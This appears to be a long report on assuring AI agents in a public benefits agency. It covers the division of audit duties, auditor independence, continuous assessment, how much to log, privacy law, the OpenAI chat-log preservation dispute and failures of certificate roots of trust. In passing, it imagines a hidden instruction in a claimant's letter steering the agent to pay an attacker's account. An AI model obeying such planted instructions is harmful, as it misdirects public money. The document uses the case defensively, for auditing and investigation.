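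The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is meant to prevent this by assigning controls to roles. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* explains that some controls have a single owner and others are shared by several parties. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 13 model security controls covering the model's integrity, its weights and the inference service, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026). Separate guidelines for each role help assessors decide what to ask of each party.

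Some of the roles are easy to match to the benefit case. The cloud company is the cloud service provider and the model company is the model provider. The agency is the AI customer and, because it built the agent, also the application provider. The matrix has a fifth role, the orchestrated service provider, which the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) define as providing the platforms that integrate and govern models within an organisation. The agency runs such a platform itself, on the cloud company's machines, to reach a model that the model company serves, so each of the three could plausibly think that this role belonged to another. CoSAI, by contrast, treats providing a model and serving it as separate roles, which would help if a reseller ran the inference service.

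The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* requires independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. But the alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) advises focusing each assessment on the components, processes and data for which the provider is responsible. This keeps each assessment manageable but assigns no one to check the connections between providers. Customers should also check what a supplier has submitted to the alliance's public registry. A listing at Level 1 of its STAR for AI programme, described in the *AI Controls Matrix*, involves only a self-assessment questionnaire, with no outside check.

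A lead assessor could close many of the gaps. Brundage and colleagues want every audit that uses specialist subcontractors to have one, who is responsible for the whole conclusion. The benefits agency's lead assessor could list each exclusion and assumption in the suppliers' reports and find out who had checked it. She could then follow one claim from the caseworker's login to the machine that processed it, and do the same with a network fault. She would need a contractual right to see both companies' records to do this.

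### Who pays, and how long a result lasts

Most assessors work for the organisation they assess, which gives them a reason to be lenient. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard showed the danger of auditors depending on a few large clients. Making the fee independent of the result only partly solves this, because the auditor may still hope for another contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers, and keeping consulting separate from auditing.

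They also want auditors to avoid depending on a single client, which is difficult because there are few frontier developers. Other professions often treat a firm's independence as threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An auditor that earned equal fees from every client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and eleven to stay below 10%. A firm that audited only frontier developers would struggle to find that many.

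Insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay instead. Insurers have reason to want accurate results, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But they care mainly about losses they cover, and might have little interest in tenants who each lose 360 euros and never claim. Brundage and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well the alternatives work and do not recommend a particular one. For the benefits agency, a national audit office would be a reasonable choice, since the agency neither selects nor pays it. The audit office would still need a legal or contractual right to examine the model company.

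A second objection is that assessments can quickly go out of date. A report on the first half of the year may describe a model that the company replaced in July. Brundage and colleagues propose checking the parts that change faster more often. Assessors would review governance once or twice a year, major releases and incidents as they happen, and the behaviour of the API continuously. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on and become invalid automatically when one of them changed. One early tool, stampr-AI, already checks APIs for changes in a model's "fingerprint", the statistical pattern of its outputs.

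Continuous evidence works well when software can detect the change. If the hash of the weights, the agent's instructions or its list of tools no longer matched the assessed version, the agency could suspend the certificate within minutes. Deciding which changes matter is harder, and the field has no agreed threshold. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions should not cost $300,000 in new testing, but adding one sentence could change how the agent treats every letter. Much of the continuous evidence also comes from the operator's own systems, so the assessor has to test the monitoring as well as read its results.

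The most serious objection is that assessments produce paperwork instead of security. Staff can spend a month collecting screenshots for an auditor instead of fixing software, and a strict audit can give a company a reason to keep awkward facts out of its records. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" and want an independent body to inspect the auditors.

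A simple comparison of incidents at certified and uncertified organisations could mislead in either direction about whether certification works. Careful organisations are more likely to seek a certificate, which would make certification look effective even if it changed nothing. They may also have better logs and so discover more of their incidents, which would make it look harmful. A convincing study would compare organisations that became certified for an outside reason, such as a new rule for suppliers, with similar uncertified ones, and would search for incidents equally thoroughly in both groups.

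The agency can test its own assessment more directly. With a senior manager's agreement, it could put last year's rate table into a copy of the system that makes no real payments, then have the assessor check that copy without telling her about the change. If she issued a clean opinion, the agency would know that her tests could not have caught the error behind the 480-euro payment.

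## How much to record: speed, storage and privacy

An assessor can tell that an agent used last year's rate table only if the system recorded which table the agent read. The simplest way to guarantee this is to record every prompt, answer, document and action, and incident investigators tend to want such a complete log. Others object that the log is itself dangerous because it collects in one place the material the agency most needs to protect.

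### Two views of a complete log

The argument for recording everything is that nobody knows in advance what an investigation will need. Before March, no one at the benefits agency thought the backup copy of the rate table mattered. Rerunning a request is a poor substitute for a record of it, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently the second time. Samples don't help much with single cases either, because if the agency kept 1% of its requests, the investigator would have a one in 100 chance of finding request 7,001.

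The first argument against recording more is legal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and allows an organisation to keep it only as long as that purpose requires. The chance that data might one day help an investigation is not enough, because that would justify keeping anything forever.

Logs are also valuable to thieves. A claimant's letter may mention an illness, a debt or a violent former partner. In the claims database, access rules limit each caseworker to her own claimants. A complete log copies the same letters, along with any passwords people pasted into prompts, into a single store that engineers, security staff and assessors all have reasons to search. Early deletion limits the damage. A service with ten million requests a day would expose 300 million of them in a breach if it deleted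 them after 30 days, and 3.65 billion if it kept them for a year. OpenAI made this argument in a lawsuit described below. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the company warned that longer retention, especially of deleted chats, would create new risks of a breach. An append-only log makes early deletion harder because it is designed to stop anyone from quietly removing an entry.

The third concern is users' confidence. A claimant who expects the agency to keep every word may leave out the illness that entitles her to a higher payment, and the decision would then be less accurate because of the log. Businesses may react too. When a court ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats, the software developer Simon Willison thought paying customers might move to providers whose deletion promises still held. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports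 on a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent.

These objections are much stronger against keeping all the text than against recording actions. The agency already has to record that it paid 480 euros, and a log entry naming the rate table reveals nothing about the claimant. The main disagreement is therefore about whether to keep prompts, answers and documents. Speed and storage also matter, but less than people often assume.

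### Answering first or writing first

When a program saves a record, the operating system usually holds it in memory and copies it to disk a little later. If the power fails before the copy is made, the record is lost. If the payment service has already told the agent "paid", this leaves a payment without a record. Because the power can fail immediately after the reply, the service can guarantee that the record survives only by forcing it to disk and waiting for confirmation before replying.

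Writing the record before replying has a milder problem. If the service crashes between the two steps, the agent gets no answer about the payment and will probably send the request again. RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a research prototype that records policy decisions about AI requests, detects the repeated request number and returns the original decision without adding a second record.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* measures what this guarantee costs. The prototype checks each request against a policy, records the decision and returns a signed receipt, which states whether it forced the record to disk. It replaces an earlier version whose released code did not reproduce the published performance figures. The August 2026 experiment ran on one computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip. It combined four ways of recording with three prompt sizes and with one, four or eight workers sending requests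 in parallel. With 20 repetitions of each combination, that made 720 conditions, each with 1,000 measured requests. These are the results for four workers and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

| Way of recording | Requests per second | Median latency | 99th-percentile latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, no record | 1,717,597 | 0.0009 ms | 0.003 ms |
| Buffered: record left in memory for later writing | 27,193 | 0.14 ms | 0.24 ms |
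| Forced to disk, data only | 240 | 16.0 ms | 34.0 ms |
| Forced to disk, data and file details | 244 | 16.0 ms | 29.7 ms |

Forcing each record to disk reduced throughput to about 242 requests a second, roughly 1/112 of the rate with buffered records. Cryptography accounts for little of the difference, because the buffered mode also signs a receipt for every request. Adding workers hardly changed throughput, because the prototype keeps all records in strict order and lets only one worker write at a time, so each forced write of about 4 milliseconds makes the other workers wait. Median latency rose from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to 16 with four and 32 with eight.

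This delay would be negligible for an agent that settles 60 claims an hour. A model company with ten million requests a day receives about 116 a second on average, so a machine like this one could keep up with ordinary traffic but would fall behind if traffic more than doubled. The experiment used one simple policy, with no language model and no network, and its figures depend heavily on the disk. Server drives with protected caches can often complete a forced write much faster. A forced write protects the record against a crash, but if the disk fails, the record survives only if another machine has a copy.

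### What batching gains

The usual remedy is to write several records at once. If a forced write takes 4 milliseconds, the disk can complete 250 a second. With 100 records in each write, that makes

250 × 100 = 25,000 records a second,

close to the buffered rate but with every record safe before its caller gets a reply. This assumes that writing 100 small records takes no longer than writing one, which is roughly true of short entries and less so of long prompts. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 does not batch its forced writes, so the experiment did not test the gain.

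Batching makes records wait for the batch to fill. At 116 requests a second, collecting 100 records would take almost 0.9 seconds, far longer than the original delay. A better rule is to write whatever has arrived each time the disk becomes free. At quiet times, most batches would then contain a single record and finish in about 4 milliseconds. At 25,000 requests a second, a record would wait an average of 2 milliseconds for the previous write to finish and 4 for its own, making the total delay 6 milliseconds on average and 8 at worst. If a write failed, none of the callers in that batch would get a confirmation, and all would have to retry.

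A language model often takes seconds to answer, so even a 16-millisecond logging delay would add only about 1% to a two-second response. Speed is therefore a poor reason not to record an agent's decisions and payments. It becomes a serious constraint lower in the stack, where a single machine can produce many thousands of events a second.

### Measured overheads at other layers

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system for this lower level. Nitro records system calls, which are programs' requests to the operating system to open files, start other programs or use the network. Investigators use such records to trace what an intruder did on a machine.

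Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than other loggers in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better on everyday workloads such as web browsing and file compression. It still adds overhead, but the settings that Zhao and colleagues chose kept the average below 32% of the test programs' own processor time under the heaviest load.

The figures for lost records matter more to an investigator. Under stress, QuickLog2, the best earlier tamper-evident system, lost between 31% and 98% of its log data, compared with 0–2.2% for Nitro. An investigator using QuickLog2 could have confirmed that the surviving entries were unaltered while most of the evidence was missing. Adding the same cryptography to eAudit, a fast logger without tamper protection, raised its losses from at most 5% to between 10% and 52%. A company that plans to add signatures to its existing logger should therefore test the combination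 at full load first.

Nitro authenticates each log entry immediately but writes it to disk up to about a second later. Its keys change after every entry, as in Schneier and Kelsey's method, so an intruder cannot alter the waiting entries undetected, but a power cut can still erase them. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 forces its writes to disk, so they survive a power cut, but someone who controls both the machine and its keys can still rewrite the log.

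Nitro-R, a variant of Nitro, drops entries that repeat within a second, which removed about 50% of entries on everyday workloads and 88% in stress tests. The paper's figures for the time this saves are inconsistent. One passage gives an average of 34% of Nitro's overhead, while another gives 24% and 11% for the two kinds of workload. Zhao and colleagues recommend plain Nitro for government and financial systems, where an investigator may need to know that a program read a file 40 times rather than once.

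*AuditableLLM* (2025) describes a system for the model layer that adds a hash-chained entry to a log each time training changes a model. In a test with a small Llama model on one workstation, logging lengthened a 1,000-step run by 5.7%, from 59.6 to 63.0 seconds, or 3.4 milliseconds per step. Each entry took 611 bytes, or 153 after compression.

That result would not apply to every kind of training. Hashing accounted for 97% of the extra time, and the test changed only a small set of added weights. A full 500-gigabyte model takes over four minutes to hash, so hashing it after each of 1,000 steps would take almost three days. A developer training all of a large model's weights would do better to log the settings of every step and hash only the versions it saves.

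### Fifty gigabytes a day

Suppose the model company receives ten million requests a day, and each prompt and answer together take 5 kilobytes. The table compares three ways of recording them. The middle row is for a structured record that leaves out the text and keeps details such as the request number, time, model version and a hash. Its size is an estimate based on the entries in *AuditableLLM*.

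| Kept for each request | Size | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 5 kilobytes | 50 gigabytes | 18.3 terabytes |
| Structured record without text | 611 bytes | 6.1 gigabytes | 2.2 terabytes |
| SHA-256 hash only | 32 bytes | 0.32 gigabytes | 0.12 terabytes |

Full text takes about 156 times as much space as hashes, but neither amount is large for a company of this size. At an illustrative price of two cents per gigabyte a month, one copy of a year's text would cost about $365 a month. Backups and search indexes might multiply that several times, but the total would still be less than an engineer's salary.

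Agents can increase the amount of storage needed, because they often resend their whole working history to the model at every step. A task with 50 calls of 100 kilobytes each would produce five megabytes of text. Ten million such tasks a day would produce 50 terabytes daily, and storing a year's worth would cost about $365,000 a month. Much of that text would be the same document repeated 50 times. The logging software could save each document once and refer to it by its hash afterwards.

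Recording only hashes would save the most space, but the investigator could not recover a text from its hash. She could only confirm a text that somebody else had kept. If the agency still had both years' rate tables, she could hash each one to see which the agent had read. But she could not tell whether the amount in the model's answer was 480 or 840 euros if nobody had kept the answer. She also couldn't search other claims for the same hidden instruction, because a hash matches only an identical letter. Even a genuine copy would fail to match if a program had changed its spacing.

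Hashes do not reliably protect privacy either. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* warns that they do not hide values that someone can guess. For example, there are only 100,000 possible payments below 1,000 euros, counting cents, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them in under a second and look for a match. To prevent this, the logging software can add a long random value to each field before hashing it, and store the random value separately under protection.

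### Four ways to limit what a log reveals

Ojewale and colleagues take a middle position. They would put hashes and redacted summaries in the shared trail, with pointers to fuller logs kept under stricter access controls. They prefer metadata to raw text, and they warn against using logs as an excuse for surveillance of workers or users.

Redaction removes names, account numbers and other personal details, usually with software that searches for them. The software can miss details that identify someone only in combination, such as a rare illness and a small village. Redaction can also remove evidence. If a hidden instruction in a letter told the agent to send money to an attacker's account, redaction might delete that account number from the log. Replacing each number with a consistent label is safer. An investigator could then see that the letter named "account B" while the verified record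 named "account A", and could ask for the real numbers if necessary.

The agency can delete text from a log that does not allow deletions by encrypting it and later destroying the key. It would encrypt each claimant's text with a separate key and build the hash chain from the encrypted version. When it no longer needs a claimant's text, it destroys that claimant's key. The encrypted entry stays in place and the chain still verifies, but nobody can read the text, even in old backups that the agency would struggle to find and edit. If all claimants shared one key, destroying it would erase everyone's text.

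Destroying the key doesn't make the text unrecoverable if someone has copied the key or the readable text, so the agency has to keep keys out of ordinary backups. An unprotected hash of the original text is also a risk, because anyone could still test guesses against it. And if the encryption weakened years later, anyone with an old copy of the encrypted text might be able to read it.

Restricting access to a log reduces the number of people who can misuse it while leaving the evidence intact. The agency might let an investigator open the text for one claim after a second official approves, and record that she did so. It could also keep the encryption keys itself and have the cloud company store only encrypted text, so that a thief there would get nothing readable. A court could still order the agency to open the log.

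Under a zero-retention contract, the provider does not keep prompts or answers. This is the strongest protection against theft from the provider's logs, but it makes the customer responsible for keeping all the evidence. If the model company had deleted everything about request 7,001, the agency would have the only copy of the answer, and the company could dispute it. To prevent this, the company could sign each answer together with its request number and give the signed copy to the agency before deleting its own.

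### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they want to use ChatGPT's logs to show how often it reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the small number it had destroyed could hardly affect the case, and that the order disregarded users' privacy on the basis of speculation. Wang set out these objections three days later in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025).

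OpenAI normally removes a chat from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes it. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order suspended this practice for ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and for most API customers. It did not affect API customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI had none of their text to preserve. The court clarified on 27 May that the order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI says it did not affect ChatGPT Edu either. OpenAI stored the preserved data separately and allowed only a small, audited legal and security team to open it.

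The duty lasted about four and a half months. The two sides agreed to end it as of 26 September 2025, and the court approved the agreement in October in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed, wherever the requests came from.

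A second dispute concerned 20 million chats that the publishers wanted to examine. In a November letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers and their expert had put the share of relevant outputs at between 0.001% and 0.006%, and argued that almost the whole sample was therefore irrelevant. The publishers disputed that they had conceded this. Those percentages imply 200 to 1,200 relevant chats, which would be enough to estimate how common such outputs were, with a margin of error of about 14% of the estimate for 200 chats and 6% for 1,200. That would be too few to follow changes from month to month, one of the reasons the Times gave for wanting more than 20 million. The sample would also be of little use for finding a particular conversation.

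OpenAI proposed searching for the relevant chats itself and handing over only those. Judge Wang rejected the proposal, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he also rejected the argument that handing over the logs would invade users' privacy. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied, after a process meant to remove or mask private information.

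In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging in The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had deleted billions of chats or made them unsearchable, replaced millions of the logs they had requested, and redacted the rest until the sample was "unusable". They also said the redactions had removed the web addresses of their own articles, according to MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI*. If so, the redaction destroyed the details under investigation. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, they also allege that OpenAI had assembled about 78 million anonymised chats for its own use before the lawsuit. These are the publishers' claims, and OpenAI's timeline of the case, which runs to the end of October 2026, lists no ruling on them.

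The logs that the publishers say OpenAI destroyed include chats that users had deleted. OpenAI sees those deletions as keeping a promise to its users, and the publishers see destruction of evidence. An operator can reduce this conflict by designing its logs so that it can preserve some records while deleting others. If OpenAI had encrypted each account's logs with a separate key, it could have kept the keys for accounts linked to the publishers' list and continued destroying the rest. The October agreement set nearly the same boundary for new chats, but only after OpenAI had preserved almost everyone's for months.

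### Deletion requests and retention duties

The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and an organisation normally has one month to respond. However, it can keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation under EU or national law, to carry out a public task, or to bring or defend a legal claim. An American court order does not by itself count as such an obligation, which put OpenAI in a difficult position with its European users. The October agreement includes no reason for releasing their logs, but the likely one is the GDPR and its Swiss and British counterparts.

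If the claimant asks the benefits agency in May to erase everything about her, the agency can refuse to erase the payment record and the caseworker's delegation, because it must account for public money. It can probably keep her letter until the time for appeals has passed. It would have trouble justifying a second copy of the letter in an engineer's debugging log, since nobody needs that copy to decide or review her claim.

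Once the EU AI Act's six-month minimum applies, the agency will have a legal reason to keep the automatic log for that period, but the Act does not require the log to contain the full text of every letter.

If the claimant suspects an underpayment and needs her data for a legal claim, the GDPR lets her ask the agency to keep data it would otherwise delete. A strict deletion schedule could harm her more than the agency, because the agency has other records of its own conduct and she may have only the bank statement. The agency should therefore tell her about the payment calculation, and how long it will keep the records, before it destroys her key.

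The GDPR does not specify whether destroying a key counts as erasure. The method seems reasonable if the encryption is sound and no copy of the key survives, but the agency should ask its data protection authority before relying on it. It is simpler to keep personal text outside the permanent log and store only a protected hash in the log. When erasure is due, the agency could delete the text and the random value used in the hash.

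### What to record at each layer

The agency should keep a full record when the log would be the only evidence of an action or decision. A hash is enough when someone else reliably keeps the original for as long as an investigator might need it. Samples suit routine measurements, where the pattern matters more than any single event. The table applies these rules to the benefit case, assuming the agency encrypts each claimant's prompts and answers with a separate key and destroys that key once the appeal period and any legal hold have ended.

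| Layer | In full | As a hash | As a sample | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility | Door entries, power and network faults, changes to cooling settings | Maintenance reports that the landlord keeps | Normal temperature readings | Staff conversations in the machine hall |
| Hardware | Firmware updates, machine swaps, failed attestation checks | Firmware files | Routine performance readings | Contents of memory |
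| Platform | Configuration changes, administrator logins, attempts to delete logs | Software packages | Successful health checks | Passwords, private keys and access tokens |
| Data | Edits to the rate table, and the name and version of each document the agent read | Claimants' letters, with the originals in the claim file | Search times | Extra copies of claimants' files |
| Model | Approvals, new versions, each loading of the weights | The weights | Results of routine quality checks | Claimants' data in test reports |
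| Inference service | Request number, time, model version and machine | Prompts and answers, with a random value added and a signature for the agency | Response times | Readable text, under a zero-retention contract |
| Applications and agents | Prompts and answers that affect a claim, tool calls, refused actions, approvals and payments | Attachments that the claim file already holds | General enquiries that lead to no action, after redaction | Caseworkers' keystrokes and unsent drafts |

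## Who should hold the root of trust, and what happens when it fails

Every signature, certificate and attestation report in the agency's records depends on a root of trust that somebody holds. The agency should know what the holder could do with that key, who would notice misuse, and which services would stop if everyone had to stop relying on it.

| Holder | Who could forge an identity | Who could notice | What stops if people withdraw their trust |
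|---|---|---|---|
| A state | Officials who control the issuing authority, a contractor that runs it, or an intruder | The person impersonated, if the state publishes what it issues | Public logins, signatures and links between agencies across the country |
| The agency itself | Its own administrators | Colleagues and auditors, but hardly any outsiders | The agency's agents and its connections to partners |
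| A hardware maker | The maker, or anyone who extracts a key from a genuine chip | Almost nobody, unless the cloud company keeps a list of its machines | Attestation for every customer with the affected chips |
| A public log with many watchers | Nobody through the log alone | Anyone who searches the log for their own name | Acceptance of new certificates, unless another log can record them |

The log can't replace the other three, because someone has to establish who a caller is before there is anything to record. Of those three, the agency's own root is the easiest to replace, but a claimant's lawyer has little reason to believe a signature that the agency's administrators could have produced. A state root gives the lawyer better evidence, but it is much harder to replace because many services depend on it.

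### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued website certificates under its own root and, as a contractor, government certificates under the Dutch state's root. An intruder entered its public web servers in June 2011 and by 10 July had issued a certificate valid for every google.com address. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the Google one and did not disclose the intrusion.

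Somebody then used that certificate to intercept Gmail traffic in Iran. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted about 300,000 internet addresses that had encountered it, nearly all of them Iranian. An Iranian user exposed the attack in late August after Chrome showed him a warning. Google had built a list of its own keys into Chrome, so the browser rejected a certificate that otherwise looked valid.

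Fox-IT found at least 531 false certificates. DigiNotar ran several certificate authorities on separate servers, but all of them belonged to one Windows domain, and a single weak administrator password gave access to them all. The signing keys were in protective hardware, which stopped the intruder from copying them but not from using them. DigiNotar kept many of its logs on machines the intruder controlled, and some of those logs had been tampered with. Fox-IT also found serial numbers that matched no known certificate, so nobody could draw up a complete list of certificates to revoke.

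The Dutch government first told the public that its own certificates were safe. Fox-IT then found that the intruder had also reached the servers that issued them. In the early hours of 3 September, Interior Minister Piet Hein Donner withdrew the government's trust in DigiNotar, and the state took over the company's operations.

Replacing the certificates was slow because they protected DigiD, the citizens' login service, along with the vehicle registry and many links between government computers. A person can click past a browser warning, but a program that exchanges tax files with another program will fail to connect. At the government's request, Microsoft waited an extra week in the Netherlands before releasing its update to block DigiNotar. Dutch users meanwhile went on trusting a breached authority so that public services could keep running. DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September.

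### Weak keys at eMudhra and in Estonia

An authority can also fail without an intruder. *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* (Otto, 2026) reports that in October 2026 researchers found eight intermediate authorities, run by the Indian company eMudhra, whose private keys anyone could guess in under a second. One of the keys was the number 4. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the public key is a fixed point on a curve multiplied by the private key, which should be an enormous random number. Anyone could have found this private key by multiplying the point by 1, 2, 3 and 4 and comparing each result with the published public key.

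*CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* (Kumar, 2026) reports that India's cybersecurity agency counted eight affected certificate authorities, six for websites and two for signing software. Chrome, Apple and Firefox blocked them, and eMudhra left the global website certificate business, according to *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026). The company blamed a script error and said it had found no evidence of misuse, according to *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (Free Press Journal, 2026). The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because a forger who had guessed one of the weak keys would have signed on his own computer and left no trace at eMudhra.

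Estonia had a similar problem. In August 2017 researchers warned its Information System Authority about a flaw in the software that generated keys on Infineon chips. An attacker could calculate a card's private key from its public key for an estimated $20,000 to $40,000 at the key length Estonia used. The flaw affected about 760,000 identity cards in a country of 1.3 million people.

The government announced the problem on 5 September and closed the public directory of card keys, but kept the cards working while engineers prepared a replacement. On 3 November it suspended the certificates that holders of affected cards had not yet renewed. The chips could also make elliptic-curve signatures, which the flaw did not affect, so Estonia did not have to print new cards. Until the end of March 2018, holders could install new keys and certificates at home with a card reader or at a police service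 point. About 35,000 people who needed the cards for work, including doctors, got priority.

Estonia coped better than the Netherlands partly because it had more time. No attacker was known to be using the flaw, and 65 days passed between the warning and the suspension. But it also helped that the chip already had a second algorithm and that many people could use a separate login on their phones in the meantime. The benefits agency could arrange a second algorithm and a separate login in advance.

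### Article 45 and the state as impersonator

A more fundamental objection to a state root is that the state might deliberately misuse it. A ministry that certifies officials could issue a second certificate for the head of housing benefits and sign a release approval in her name. It could also revoke a claimant's digital identity and so lock her out of her own appeal. Kazakhstan gave this concern some basis in 2019, when it told residents to install a government root certificate that let the state read their encrypted traffic. Browser makers blocked the certificate.

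In the EU, this objection became a dispute over Article 45 of the revised eIDAS regulation. The article requires browsers to recognise qualified website certificates, which identify the organisation behind a site. In November 2023 several hundred researchers warned in an open letter that any member state could approve a provider whose certificates every browser would have to accept, and that a government could use those certificates to intercept traffic throughout the EU. They also objected to a clause barring browsers from adding their own requirements, which they feared would prevent browsers from requiring public logging.

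The European Commission replied that browsers would have to recognise these certificates only for displaying the identity of a site's owner. In its view, the article does not regulate how browsers set up encrypted connections or decide which keys to accept for them.

The final text, Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, took effect on 20 May 2024. It keeps the duty to recognise the certificates and the bar on extra mandatory requirements. A recital supports the Commission's reading by leaving browsers free to choose how they authenticate domains and encrypt traffic. Under a new Article 45a, a browser maker with substantiated concerns about a security breach can act against particular certificates, but must notify the Commission and the national supervisor, among others. If the supervisor leaves the provider's qualified status in place, it asks the browser maker to lift the measures.

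This largely addresses the fear of interception, because a browser can rely on an ordinary certificate for encryption and use the qualified one only to show the site owner's name. Browser makers could also have blocked DigiNotar under Article 45a without waiting for permission. The text gives them less room to act against an authority that is persistently careless but has had no proven breach, and they have removed several such authorities in the past. The assurance about encryption is in a recital, which guides courts but creates no duty of its own.

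Article 45 covers only browsers, so the agency can still choose which roots its payment service accepts. It could accept a state certificate as proof of who owns an agent but still require its own credential before paying anything.

### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

A weakness in a signature algorithm is worse than a bad holder because it can affect every holder that uses the algorithm. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in the underlying mathematics that "have always existed". The companies had already reported the weaknesses to the US government, and said NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. They are withholding their methods and plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years early.

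The next day, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reported that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards. It was also unclear whether the findings break those standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

The best public clues concern P-256, a very widely used 256-bit elliptic curve. An NSA advisory of 2 December told operators to look for several kinds of algorithm, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, but did not list RSA, the older alternative. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred that 256-bit curves are broken or much weaker than experts had thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less sure, because earlier NSA guidance had already preferred P-384 and long RSA keys. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett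 (2026) found it odd that the NSA tolerates 2,048-bit RSA for old systems but not P-256, which the usual estimates rate as stronger.

Google's response on 3 December makes Valsorda's inference more plausible. Chrome will stop trusting certificate authority keys on P-256 from 15 March 2027 and will show a full-page warning on sites that depend on them (Google, *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026). Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 is broken. To cryptographers, "broken" can mean that an attack is faster than expected but still needs very large resources. Chrome will still accept individual websites' P-256 keys, so Google probably does not think they are easy to break. A stolen authority key is more dangerous than a stolen website key because it lets a thief impersonate any site instead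 of just one.

Chrome's deadline shows how much can depend on one choice of algorithm. Hurst (2026) estimates in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that about one in four unexpired web certificates comes from an authority that Chrome's rule will affect, although nearly all of those certificates will expire before March. The rule exempts private authorities that an organisation has added to Chrome. The benefits agency's internal issuer could therefore stay on P-256 with no outside pressure to change.

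Waiting would be a mistake for the agency. Valsorda points out that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable root is still trusted. If the payment service trusts both a new post-quantum root and an old P-256 one, an attacker who can break P-256 can forge a certificate under the old root. Encryption, by contrast, improves immediately for each connection that moves to the new algorithms.

Official timetables are also changing. In October, NIST deprecated the use of RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, according to Ivezic (2026) in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. Soghoian reports that NIST now plans a faster timetable.

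The new algorithms could weaken too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an AI-discovered attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production system. On 30 November the company published theoretical results about lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Johnson reports that the results suggest these foundations are somewhat weaker than expected but give no reason to abandon the standards, and the two companies say the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated. An agency that has to replace its roots in 2027 should assume it will have to do so again.

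### Keeping old signed logs valid

A log signature has to stay unforgeable for as long as anybody relies on the log, whereas a signature on a live connection only has to be unforgeable when it is used. Suppose the model company signed a tree head with a P-256 key in March 2027, and by 2035 anyone can calculate P-256 private keys. Someone could then write a different log, sign its tree head with the company's old key and date it March 2027. A court could not tell which log was genuine, because both signatures would be valid.

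A renewed timestamp prevents this. Let r be the root hash of the log. The agency gets a first timestamp when it closes the month's log, and a second, under a stronger algorithm, while the first is still sound:

t₁ = Sign_old(r ‖ March 2027)

t₂ = Sign_new(r ‖ t₁ ‖ January 2028)

In 2035 the investigator starts with t₂, which nobody can forge. It shows that t₁ already existed in January 2028. If nobody could forge the old signature at that time, t₁ and its date must be genuine. The agency adds another timestamp whenever the newest algorithm starts to look weak. The new timestamp must also cover the old certificates and revocation records, because the services that supplied them may have closed by 2035.

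Getting a new timestamp takes little work because one root covers the whole log, even if it holds billions of entries. If the hash function were weakening, a forger might find a different log with the same root r, so the agency would have to hash all the entries again with a stronger function before asking for a new timestamp. The NSA's published list of algorithms to look for contains no hash functions.

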